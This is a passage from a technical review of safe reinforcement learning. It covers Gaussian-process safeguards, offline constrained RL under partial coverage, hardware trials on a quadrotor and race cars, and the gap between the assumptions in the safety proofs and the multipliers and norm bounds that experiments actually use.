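Zhao and colleagues tested the full method on a simulated two-joint arm with one-metre links, next to a wall one metre from its base. The state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. They started with $\tau = 0.5$ and reduced it by 1% at a time until the check in step 3 succeeded at $\tau = 0.174$. The final dataset had 2,516 transitions, and the resulting $k$ was 2.54. They then sampled 100 states at each of many arm positions. Many of these states had no safe action with $k = 0.1$, but all of them had one with $k = 2.54$. In two runs of 2,000 steps (two simulated seconds) each, the true index always stayed below its upper bound.

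The arm's angular velocities were limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, which kept the grid small. With the same spacing, a range ten times wider for both joints would require about a hundred times as many transitions, too many for an exact GP. The calculation also assumed that the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics were known.

For harder tasks, Zhao and colleagues replaced the GP with a deep GP, an approximation that can handle large datasets but has no such error bound. Instead of the grid, they used the first million transitions from an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent (PPO) as training data. The tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated benchmarks in which a robot must reach goals or push a box while avoiding circular hazards. The table shows reward and safety cost relative to PPO without a safeguard, averaged over five random seeds.

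| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Push task: reward | Push task: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.079 | 0.794 | 1.008 | 0.353 |
| CPO | 1.022 | 0.436 | 0.990 | 0.258 |
| PPO-SL | 0.997 | 1.035 | 1.011 | 1.071 |
| Safeguard with deep GP | 0.939 | 0.010 | 0.884 | 0.0006 |

The safeguard cut the cost by about 99% or more and the reward by 6% to 12%. PPO-SL also uses a safeguard trained on offline data, but its model is linear and has no error bounds, and PPO-SL did not reduce the cost. The theorem does not cover these results, so they are evidence only that the design works well in practice. The costs in the table also leave out the PPO run that produced the data, in which nothing kept the robot away from the hazards.

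Even ten years of factory logs would be less useful for this method than the data Zhao and colleagues had. Operators avoid driving a machine fast towards a wall, so their logs contain few transitions from the states where the safeguard most needs a recorded action. Without data there, the GP's error bars stay wide, and the safeguard may reject every action. Recording the missing transitions on a real machine would mean deliberately putting it into those dangerous states before any guarantee applies. The method therefore suits designers who have a good simulator or a machine they can test safely. Like the other GP methods, it also relies on correct kernel settings.

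### Linear Markov decision processes

A separate line of theory asks what an agent can learn from logs that it did not choose, usually with limits on expected cost. Much of it assumes a linear Markov decision process (linear MDP), which despite its name is different from a system with linear dynamics. In a linear MDP the *probability* of each next state is linear in a list of $d$ known features:

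$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \psi_j(s,a)\,\mu_j(s') .$$

The designers supply the features $\psi_j$, and the functions $\mu_j$ are unknown. The reward is linear in the same features.

Suppose a delivery robot's next position follows one distribution on a clear floor and another in a crowd. For each state and action, it follows a mixture of the two, weighted by a known degree of crowding between 0 and 1. This system is a linear MDP with two features, and the two distributions can have any shape. In the linear system $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + w_t$ with Gaussian noise, the next state follows a bell curve centred on $ax_t+bu_t$. Because the centre can be anywhere, no finite list of distributions can produce all these curves as mixtures. The standard linear system with Gaussian noise is therefore not a linear MDP, and results about one do not carry over to the other.

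The assumption is useful because it makes the long-run value of every policy linear in the features too. To evaluate a policy, an agent only has to estimate $d$ coefficients, even if there are billions of states.

### Learning when the data cover one good policy

Older offline theory often required full coverage, meaning data on the states and actions that every possible policy would visit. Few real logs provide this. Partial coverage requires data only on the states and actions that one good policy would visit. No state-action pair may be more than $C^*$ times as common under that policy as in the data, so a smaller constant $C^*$ means better coverage. If the good policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 1% of the log, $C^*$ is at least 10.

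Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, prove that under partial coverage an agent can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a number of transitions of order

$$\frac{(C^*)^2\, d^3}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The number of states does not appear. The bound is still large. With $C^* = 10$, ten features, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is about 100 billion.

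The algorithm is primal-dual, meaning it treats learning as a game. One side adjusts the policy to increase the reward, and the other sets penalties for breaking the rules that a valid solution must satisfy. In the constrained version, these rules include the safety limits. An earlier algorithm of this kind, in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023), ran a complete inner optimisation for every step of the outer one and needed fresh data each time, so halving $\varepsilon$ required 16 times as much data. Hong and Tewari avoid the inner loop by considering only combinations of features that occur in the log, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as much data.

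They also give a version that measures coverage by features instead of states. The best policy's average feature vector must be a combination of feature vectors in the data, much as the rank condition for linear dynamics requires data in every direction. The delivery robot could then learn about a crowded corridor it has never visited, if the log includes other crowded places.

These results need features chosen in advance. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must learn the features, but they do so online and with random exploratory actions. For the policies that the algorithm recommends, regret and total violation grow like $\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds. Counting the exploratory actions as well raises the rate to $K^{3/4}$. At 10,000 rounds, $\sqrt K$ is 100 and $K^{3/4}$ is 1,000. The guarantee limits only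 total violations, so individual episodes can still be unsafe.

### What remains without linear features

Learning from data with partial coverage does not require linear structure. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) presents PDOCRL, an algorithm for general classes of functions, such as neural networks.

A primal-dual method normally raises the penalty for violating a constraint when its current policy violates it. To check this, it must estimate the costs of every intermediate policy, and a log with partial coverage may contain no information about them. Ko and colleagues therefore work with weights on the logged transitions, which are high for transitions that the policy would produce more often than they appear in the log.

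Most earlier methods of this kind learn the weights first and then derive a policy by weighted imitation of the logged data. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which this second step often picks the wrong policy from finite data, even though the weights are good. PDOCRL avoids the step by treating the policy as a separate variable from the start, a technique Ko and colleagues borrowed from work on linear MDPs.

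With $n$ transitions, the policy's reward falls short of the best, and its costs exceed their limits, by at most about

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{\log(\text{number of candidate functions}/\delta)}{n}} ,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. With $C^* = 10$, a million candidates for each of the three functions it learns, $\delta = 0.01$ and a million transitions, this is about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer who needs to meet the limit in full would have to aim for a stricter one.

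This generality requires an extra assumption, that the candidate functions include the exact value function of every policy the algorithm might consider, along with certain combinations of these functions. Without this assumption, the game can produce a policy that is not optimal, even if the best policy and its value function are among the candidates. Linear MDPs satisfy the corresponding requirement automatically, because every policy's value is linear in the features. Linear structure also allows coverage to be measured in features and calculations to involve only $d$ unknowns. The $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate and the tolerance for partial coverage do not depend on linear structure.

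Both algorithms need an upper bound on $C^*$, which depends on a policy that is not yet known. Both also return a policy picked at random from those produced during the game. If half of these policies have an expected cost of 1 and half have an expected cost of 3, a limit of 2 holds on average over the draw, but the deployed policy may well have an expected cost of 3.

### Benchmark scores for PDOCRL

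Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight simulated tasks from BulletGym, in which balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" must move quickly within safety limits. Safe expert policies, trained with various cost limits, had produced the datasets, so coverage was probably better than in most industrial logs. A cost of 1 means that the policy exactly uses up its limit. These are averages over the eight tasks:

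| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all data (BC-All) | 0.64 | 3.36 |
| Imitation of safe data (BC-Safe) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| CDT, a transformer | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| COptiDICE, an earlier method with weights | 0.55 | 2.55 |
| PDOCRL | 0.30 | 0.30 |

PDOCRL was the only method with an average cost below 1 in every task. With the cars it earned good rewards, 0.80 and 0.63, at a cost of 0.11, but with the ants its rewards were 0.03 and 0.00, and in one drone task the reward was −0.26. A policy that earns no reward may be safe only because it hardly moves, like the Hopper robot that stood still under its shield. Simply imitating the safe data earned much higher rewards on average. Its average cost was also below the limit, though not in every task.

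In the other drone task, PDOCRL's mean cost was 0.84, but the standard deviation was 1.01, so some runs must have exceeded the limit. The clearest result comes from comparing PDOCRL with a version that derives its policy from the weights afterwards. That version had an average cost of 1.96 and a reward of −0.22, which supports making the policy a separate variable.

### Outliers and a changed environment

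Even when a log covers the right states, what an agent learns from it can be wrong, because sensors fail and surroundings change after the recording. Hickman, Lu and Prince (2025), in *Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine offline and online learning to deal with both problems. Their agent first learns from a log, then uses what it learned to guide exploration while it keeps updating its model.

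They replace the GP with a Student-t process, whose distributions have heavier tails. For the same kernel settings, the two processes make the same mean prediction, but the variance of the Student-t process is the GP's variance multiplied by

$$\frac{\nu + y^\top K^{-1} y - 2}{\nu + n - 2},$$

where $\nu$ sets the weight of the tails, $y$ contains the $n$ observed values and $K$ is their covariance under the model. If the model fits, $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is close to $n$ and the factor is close to 1. With $\nu = 3$ and ten observations, an outlier that raises this term from 10 to 100 multiplies the variance by 9 and the standard deviation by 3. A GP's error bars would not change, because they do not depend on the observed values. However, the factor is the same at every input, so one bad reading makes the agent more cautious everywhere. The outlier also pulls the mean prediction just as far as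 in a GP, unless the two processes learn different kernel settings.

The agent has one model for reward and one for safety, and neither describes the dynamics. It considers an action safe if it predicts a sufficient distance to the nearest unsafe state and the uncertainty is below a threshold. It takes the safe action with the highest predicted reward. If it considers no action safe, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward and learns from the result. The method therefore reduces violations but cannot rule them out.

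Hickman and colleagues tested it in a grid world where the agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe squares. The log came from random actions, and they corrupted a share of it, typically 20% to 40%, by multiplying the recorded values by a large factor such as 40 or 80. Between offline training and deployment they also moved some of the unsafe squares. Over 45 configurations, each with 250 episodes, the averages were:

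| | Student-t process | GP |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 250 episodes | 35 | 58 |
| Episodes that reached the goal | 92% | 86% |
| Steps per episode | 25 | 38 |

The total cost, which counts visits to unsafe squares, was 40% lower with the Student-t process. But the corrupted entries were easy to spot. They had false positions as well as false values, and on a ten-by-ten grid a coordinate of 5 turned into 200 or more. A range check before training would have removed most of them, and a GP trained on the cleaned data would have been a stronger baseline. Subtler errors, such as a sensor that drifts by a few per cent, would better test the Student-t process's heavier tails. The grid world also has deterministic moves and no continuous dynamics, unlike the race car in the next section, which goes from offline to online learning.

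## Trials on real robots

On a real robot, the controller has to finish computing before the next step is due, measurements arrive late, and violating a safety limit can break the machine. Deisenroth and Rasmussen trained a cart-pole controller on real hardware, but without safety limits. Hardware trials with such limits range from tuning two parameters of a drone's controller to learning a driving policy.

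### Tuning a quadrotor without modelling it

A GP can help a robot learn safely even if nobody uses it to model the dynamics. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor. Along one axis its motion has four state variables: position $x$, velocity $\dot x$, pitch angle and angular velocity. The controller sets the desired pitch angle,

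$$u = k_1 (x - r) + k_2 \dot x ,$$

where $r$ is the target position. A proprietary on-board controller then carries out the command, and because its workings are unknown, an accurate model of the whole system is hard to write down.

The GP models performance as a function of the two gains $k_1$ and $k_2$. Each measurement is a five-second trial in which the drone moves a metre to the side. The algorithm counts a pair of gains as safe if the GP's prediction minus two standard deviations is above a threshold. It then tries the most uncertain of the safe pairs that either might be the best or might, if they perform well, allow it to certify new pairs as safe. The threshold has to be lower than the initial controller's performance, since otherwise the algorithm could not certify any neighbouring gains.

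The algorithm could choose from 10,000 pairs, including some that would certainly have crashed the drone. It started from a stable pair that performed poorly. In 30 trials, or two and a half minutes of flight, no pair it tried fell below the threshold, and the best one moved the drone quickly and smoothly. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an ordinary optimiser of this kind would have started with the most uncertain pair, which makes the drone unstable.

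This is an efficient way to tune a controller, but "safe" here means only that the five-second score is high enough. A drone that brushed a wall and still scored well would count as safe. The score also applies to only one manoeuvre, while a dynamics model can predict others. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of gains. At 100 values each, two gains give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. In their overview of the field, Schoellig and colleagues therefore list this kind of tuning as a method for controllers with few parameters.

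### Correcting a race car's physical model

*Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) presents a predictive controller that adds a GP correction to a physical model of the dynamics. Its chance constraints account for the GP's uncertainty, so it keeps wider safety margins where the model is uncertain. On remote-controlled race cars, it improved performance and safety over a controller that used the physical model alone.

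The journal version of *Cautious Model Predictive Control Using Gaussian Process Regression* reports a sampling time of 20 milliseconds for the car's controller, or 50 decisions per second, while the simulated pendulum controller of Prajapat and colleagues needed about 105 milliseconds per step. The car's controller is fast because it approximates both the distribution of future states and the solution to the planning problem. The trial therefore shows that a GP correction can help a fast machine in real time, but it does not test a proven guarantee.

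A companion paper, *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017), tests a similar controller only in simulated races.

*Time Optimal Learning Based LTV MPC for Autonomous Racing* replaces a nonlinear model with linear ones that change along the track, which cuts the average computation time from 66 to 2.5 milliseconds but lengthens the lap by 0.6%. Adding a GP that learns the error in the sideways tyre force then shortens the lap by 2%, or 1.2 seconds in a one-minute lap. The tests took place in simulation and on a purpose-built track.

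The GP's role in these cars is modest because a controller using only the physical model can already drive them. An agent that has to find a better policy must also decide where to explore.

### ActSafe, the predecessor

*ActSafe* explores for a fixed number of episodes before it pursues reward. In each episode, the agent considers only policies whose expected cost stays within the budget for every dynamics function inside the GP's confidence bound. It then runs the policy with the highest total uncertainty along its path.

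With high probability, every episode meets the expected-cost limit, and the final policy is close to the best policy the agent could safely reach. The number of exploration episodes in the theorem grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with GP models, the agent explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraint. A version that relied on the GP's mean prediction was unsafe. The first agent's caution lowered its final reward. For tasks with camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaced the GP, and the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

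The method has two drawbacks that its successors try to remove. The agent ignores reward during the exploration phase, however long that lasts. Also, nobody can exactly compute the worst case over all dynamics inside the confidence bound, so the implementation uses a substitute that the theorem does not cover.

### Safety in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues replace the worst case with a finite list of sampled dynamics. Their algorithm draws $M$ functions $f^1,\dots,f^M$ from the GP before learning begins. In episode $n$ the agent solves

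$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi,\mu_n) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for every } m, \qquad J_s(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d_\sigma .$$

Here $J_r(\pi,\mu_n)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ if the GP's mean prediction is right, $J_c(\pi,f^m)$ is its expected total cost if the $m$-th sample is right, and $d$ is the budget. $J_s$ is the expected sum of the GP's standard deviations along the path.

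If a car would hit an obstacle under just one of 30 samples, that can rule out the policy. The algorithm uses new data to correct the samples by clipping them to the GP's confidence interval. If the interval at some input runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and a sample's value there is 0.9, the algorithm lowers it to 0.6. Clipping cannot move a sample further from the true function as long as that function lies inside the interval.

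With enough samples, at least one is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, by the bound described earlier. The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining difference:

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\,\sqrt{q}\;\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. This margin is demanding. With four state variables, 50 steps, a highest cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.001 gives a margin of 50, which is the highest total cost an episode can have. To reduce the margin to 5, the closest sample must be within 0.0001 of the truth, a thousandth of the noise, and such a small tolerance requires an enormous number of samples.

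Under these conditions, the safety theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-2\delta$ that every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most $d$. One $\delta$ accounts for the chance that no sample is close to the truth, and the other for the chance that the GP's confidence bound fails. The guarantee holds for all episodes at once, but it bounds only the expected cost.

### Exploration as a constraint

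Many algorithms encourage exploration by adding an uncertainty bonus to the reward. The designer has to choose the bonus's weight, and a poor choice makes the agent explore too much or too little. In the problem above, the agent instead maximises reward alone but must visit places with a total uncertainty of at least $d_\sigma$. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the constraint has no effect.

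The agent uses the same constraint to decide when to stop exploring. Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, the model is accurate along the path of every policy that the agent can certify as safe, so further exploration would hardly change its choice. The agent then drops the exploration constraint and returns the safe policy with the highest reward.

The second theorem shows that this happens within a finite number of episodes on the order of $\gamma^3/\varepsilon^2$, where $\gamma$ is the maximum information gain and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. The final policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the reward of the best policy that keeps a margin from the cost limit and is connected to the starting set by a continuous series of policies that also keep that margin.

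The proof is by contradiction. If the agent stopped without certifying some policy on this connected path, the path would contain two almost identical policies, one certified and one not. Because they visit almost the same states, the model would be accurate for both. The uncertified policy meets the true limit by more than the model's error, so it would also meet the limit under every sample. The agent would therefore have certified it.

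This argument requires the information gain to grow more slowly than the cube root of the number of observations. Given the growth rate stated earlier, a Matérn kernel meets this condition only if its smoothness $\nu$ exceeds the number of inputs $D$. SageDynX needed only $\nu > D/2$.

The theoretical threshold $d_\sigma$ is also very small. With the numbers above, $\beta_n = 5$, a highest reward of 1 per step and $\varepsilon = 5$, the threshold is 0.001 for the whole episode, or 0.00002 per step. Vignola and colleagues say the theoretical value is hard to estimate in practice, and they set the threshold by trial.

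### Pendulum and cart-pole comparisons

The first tests of the method used GP models on two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart-pole that the agent must swing up. The cost was angular speed for the pendulum, with a limit of 6, and the cart's distance from the centre for the cart-pole, with a limit of 1.5. The cart-pole agent started with some recorded data, while the pendulum agent needed none. Each method had five runs.

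The agent came close to the best possible reward in both tasks without exceeding the limit in any episode. A version that applied the limit only to the GP's mean prediction exceeded it in both tasks. On the pendulum, the agent learned faster than two versions of *ActSafe*, which explored for three and five episodes, respectively, before pursuing reward. The exploration constraint made little difference in the first episode because the most rewarding policy was already informative enough.

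These runs drew a fresh value at every step, which the theory does not cover. A separate comparison helps to bridge the gap. It includes a version that keeps each sampled function throughout, as the proof requires, and another that draws new functions from the updated GP in every episode:

| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions, clipped | −190.3 ± 1.1 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | None |
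| New functions each episode, clipped | −195.6 ± 7.0 | −275.1 ± 1.1 | Small, cart-pole only |
| Fresh value at every step | −185.5 ± 2.6 | −274.8 ± 1.2 | None |

The second version's violations average 0.025 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.057. These figures are consistent with one run exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13 and the other four staying within it.

Even the version with fixed functions uses 30 samples instead of the number the theorem requires, and its planner subtracts a penalty for violations instead of ruling them out, as the theorem assumes. The comparison therefore supports the idea of checking many models but does not test the proof.

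### Five neural networks on a race car

The hardware trial used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a target behind a set of tyres. The car had seven state variables and two actions, and it received a new command 60 times per second. A motion-capture system tracked the car, but the measurements arrived late and the car responded to commands with a delay. To compensate, Vignola and colleagues gave the agent a window of recent states and actions, totalling 45 numbers.

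The cost was the kinetic energy the car would lose in collisions with the tyres. The budget of 15 permitted light contact but not hard crashes. Before the agent took control, a safe but mediocre policy drove the car for 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes at 60 steps per second. The agent trained on these transitions, then learned online for 75 episodes. The whole experiment ran three times.

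According to the paper, the agent earned more reward than the initial policy and stayed safe throughout. A version that had the same initial training but applied the limit only to the average cost prediction had higher costs during learning.

This trial used five neural networks instead of a GP. An exact GP on 25,000 transitions would need a matrix of 625 million entries, and 45 inputs are far too many for a general kernel to cover with so little data. Each network predicts the next state, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty. Another network, called a critic, estimates the long-run cost under each of the five models, and the agent tries to keep all five estimates within the budget.

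This version keeps the theory's design, in which a policy must look safe in every model, exploration is a constraint, and prior data provide a safe start. But it has no safety guarantee, and Vignola and colleagues call it an empirical heuristic. The safety theorem requires one model that is close to the truth everywhere, and no result shows that five trained networks include one. The theorem also assumes exact expected costs, which the critic only estimates.

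If each of the five networks independently had an even chance of underestimating the danger, the probability that all five would do so is 1 in 32, or about 3%. In practice the networks are not independent, because they are trained on the same log. If the log contains no fast turns near the tyres, all five may make the same wrong prediction.

Adding networks to the ensemble helps somewhat. On a simulated cart-pole, five networks were enough to keep the agent safe, and larger ensembles kept it further from the limit but earned slightly less reward. This result still does not show how the networks behave in conditions missing from the data.

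### SOOPER and the conservative prior policy

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses one cautious policy as its safety net. That policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. During an episode, the agent adds up the cost so far and estimates the future cost if it takes its preferred action now and follows the cautious policy afterwards. It takes the preferred action only if

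$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q(x_t,u_t) < d ,$$

where $c_\tau$ is the cost at step $\tau$, $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, and $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost. Otherwise the cautious policy acts.

Suppose a car has a budget of 15 and has already used 4. If a sharp turn followed by cautious driving would use at most 9 more, the total (ignoring the discount) is 13, so the car may turn. If the turn brings the car closer to a tyre and the estimate rises to 12, the total is 16, so the cautious policy takes over.

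SOOPER makes $Q$ pessimistic by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the cost at every step. In the theory, the penalty's weight is large: about 18,000 with seven state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, noise of 0.1, $\beta = 5$ and a maximum cost of 1. An uncertainty of only 0.001 then adds 18 to the cost of a single step, which is more than the whole budget in the example.

When the agent plans inside its model, the episode ends if the cautious policy takes over. The final reward is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. The agent also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it explores while pursuing the task rather than in a separate phase.

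This allows a stronger performance guarantee. The theorem for *ActSafe* covers the reward of the final policy. For SOOPER, the total regret over $N$ episodes grows at most like $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the maximum information gain. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average regret per episode approaches zero. Every episode also meets the expected-cost limit with high probability.

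The power of $7/2$ makes the bound loose in short runs. If $\Gamma$ were 10 and all other constants were 1, the bound on average regret per episode would fall below 1 only after ten million episodes. For a Matérn kernel, the bound grows more slowly than $N$ only if $\nu$ is more than three times the number of inputs.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that, from every state, the cautious policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A policy that learned to drive slowly may never have practised recovering at high speed close to a tyre, and the exploring agent may hand it control in that situation.

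The hardware trial used the same kind of race car at 60 steps per second. The cautious policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car, and the agent then learned on the real car. Over five runs, it reached about twice the cautious policy's reward, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In five more runs, the agent started from a policy trained on 25,000 real transitions and also improved without exceeding the budget.

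SOOPER has the same gap between theory and practice, because its model on the car is again an ensemble of neural networks. The safety theorem is stated for any calibrated model, so it would apply to an ensemble whose error bounds held everywhere, if the theorem's other assumptions also held. But the paper proves calibration only under the assumptions for GPs, and it estimates the networks' uncertainty from how much they disagree. The cautious policy has the advantage of not changing as the networks learn. However, the decision to switch to it depends on the networks, so if they are overconfident, SOOPER may switch too late.

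Simulations give some reassurance about the design. The agent stayed within its limits when random errors of up to 0.25 were added to actions that range from −1 to 1, even though the cautious policy had trained without such errors. Vignola and colleagues later compared the method with their own on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task and the same recorded data for both. Both stayed safe, and theirs earned more reward.

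### What a few runs can establish

| | Quadrotor tuning | Sampled models | SOOPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | AR.Drone 2.0 | Race car | Race car |
| State variables | 4 | 7, or 45 inputs with recent history | Same set-up |
| Steps per second | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Learned model | GP for performance | Five neural networks | Ensemble of neural networks |
| Prior knowledge | One safe pair of gains | 25,000 transitions from a safe policy | Cautious policy from a simulator or a log |
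| Amount of testing | 30 trials | 3 runs of 75 episodes | 5 runs for each cautious policy |
| Violations | None below the threshold | Average cost within the budget | Average cost within the budget |
| Gain | Faster, smoother response | More reward than the initial policy | About twice the reward, from the simulator's policy |

Trials of this size can rule out frequent failures. If the car had an independent 10% chance of exceeding its budget in each episode, 225 episodes without a failure would be practically impossible. The trials also expose the agent to real delays and tyre friction, and show that the computation runs fast enough to control the car in real time.

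The robot trials give little information about rare failures. If none of the 225 episodes exceeded the budget, the failure rate per episode could still be as high as 1.3%, at 95% confidence. This assumes the episodes are independent, but all 75 episodes of a run share the same initial training and much of the same data. There are only three runs, so the share of runs containing a failure could be as high as 63%. For the 30 quadrotor trials, the corresponding limit is about 10% per trial.

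The published costs are also averages over runs. Three episodes with costs of 0, 0 and 40 average 13.3, which is within the limit of 15 even though one episode far exceeds it. Comparing the average with the limit is the right check for an expected-cost constraint, but it does not show how often the car crashed.

The comparison with the mean-only version is also weaker because each method had only three runs. Even if all three mean-only runs had broken the limit and none of the full method's runs had, chance would put all three failures on the mean-only side one time in 20 if the two methods were equally safe.

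To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 10,000 fails, a team would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure. At half a minute each, including the reset, that is 250 hours of driving, and the failure rate would be uncertain again after any change to the policy or the surroundings. The car in these trials drove around one arrangement of tyres in one arena. For a failure that occurs once in a million episodes, testing on a small robot is impractical, and a designer would have to rely on a proof whose assumptions hold for the real machine.

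## Tests of the assumptions

In proofs for GP dynamics, the multiplier $\beta$ sets how many standard deviations of margin the agent must leave. Vignola and colleagues use a version with the maximum information gain $\gamma$:

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\big(\gamma + 1 + \ln(d/\delta)\big)} .$$

With a norm bound $B$ of 1, $\gamma = 10$, four state variables ($d = 4$) and a permitted failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, $\beta$ is about 6.5.

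Published experiments use much smaller multipliers than the theorem requires. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list constants of 2, 3 and 4 from earlier work on SafeOpt, the family of algorithms that Berkenkamp and colleagues used to tune their quadrotor. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the theoretical value with a rule of thumb. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) uses a factor of 2 under a square root, or about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model's standard deviation is 0.1, the theorem requires a margin of 0.65, while a multiplier of 2 gives 0.2.

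Part of this gap comes from loose theory. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) replaces the maximum information gain with the information in the collected data. With 50 noisy measurements, the resulting multiplier was between 4.2 and 5.0, depending on the kernel and $\delta$. In tests on 50 random functions, with 10,000 datasets for each, every interval contained the true function. A valid multiplier can therefore be close to 4, but the common choice of 2 is less than half of any value computed there.

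### What a small multiplier costs

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 random functions of one input, all with a norm of exactly 10. SafeOpt had to find a high value of each function without ever measuring a value below a threshold. The last column gives the final value reached as a share of the best possible value, after subtracting the threshold from both.

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
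|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound of 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound of 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, which uses a slope limit | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The failures are concentrated in a few functions. On average, 4% of runs were unsafe, but on the worst function more than a quarter were. The average therefore understates the risk for an engineer whose one machine behaves like that function.

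Choosing a large $B$ when unsure of its value can also fail, because the agent may never get started. This happened in 30% of runs even with the correct norm, and in 68% with twice that norm. These percentages do not carry over directly to a dynamics model, because SafeOpt models a performance score instead, but the safety proofs for both kinds of model use the same kind of interval.

### Why data cannot certify the norm bound

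Measurements can show that a norm bound is too low, but they can't show that it is high enough. If noise-free measurements at inputs $Z$ gave the values $y$, every function that fits them has a norm of at least

$$\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y} ,$$

where $K$ is the table of kernel values among the inputs. There is no corresponding upper limit. Take any function that is zero at every measured input and add a multiple of it to the true function. The data stay the same, but the norm can grow without limit. If an output equals 1 at inputs 0.5 apart, for example, it may be 1 everywhere, or it may drop to −1 somewhere between two of them.

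*Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains the norm by splitting a function into components, where component $j$ has size $w_j$ and the kernel gives it a weight $\lambda_j$. The squared norm is then

$$\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\lambda_j} .$$

Smooth kernels give rapid oscillations tiny weights. A ripple of size 0.01 with a weight of $10^{-8}$ adds 10,000 to the squared norm, so the norm is at least 100. Measurement noise could easily hide such a ripple.

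According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently cannot derive an upper bound on the norm from what they typically know about a system. Recent work therefore tries to estimate the norm from data, with an extra assumption about what happens between measurements.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) starts from the lower limit on the norm described above, which rises as data accumulate. The method estimates the full norm by extrapolating from how quickly the approximation error falls. A narrow dip that no measurement has sampled does not affect that trend, so the estimate does not account for it.

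In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate random functions that fit the data, compute their norms, and take one of the largest as $B$. They prove that this value exceeds the true norm with a chosen probability, and they used the method to tune controllers in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum. By their formula, 64 random functions are enough for a probability of 90% at 99% confidence. This number is small because the theorem assumes that the true norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Designers set that distribution by choosing how many kernel functions to add up and how large their coefficients may be, so they have to guess these settings instead of $B$.

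A more promising repair reduces how much an overestimated norm widens the uncertainty interval. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimisation to compute the narrowest interval that a norm bound and a hard limit on the noise allow. In a test with very noisy data on a grid, doubling the norm bound from 1,200 to 2,400 widened this interval by only 20%, from 20.3 to 24.4 on average, while the corresponding GP interval grew from 1,090 to 2,158. A designer who can bound the noise can therefore choose a generous norm bound, although it still has to be at least as large as the true norm.

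### Limits on slope instead of norm

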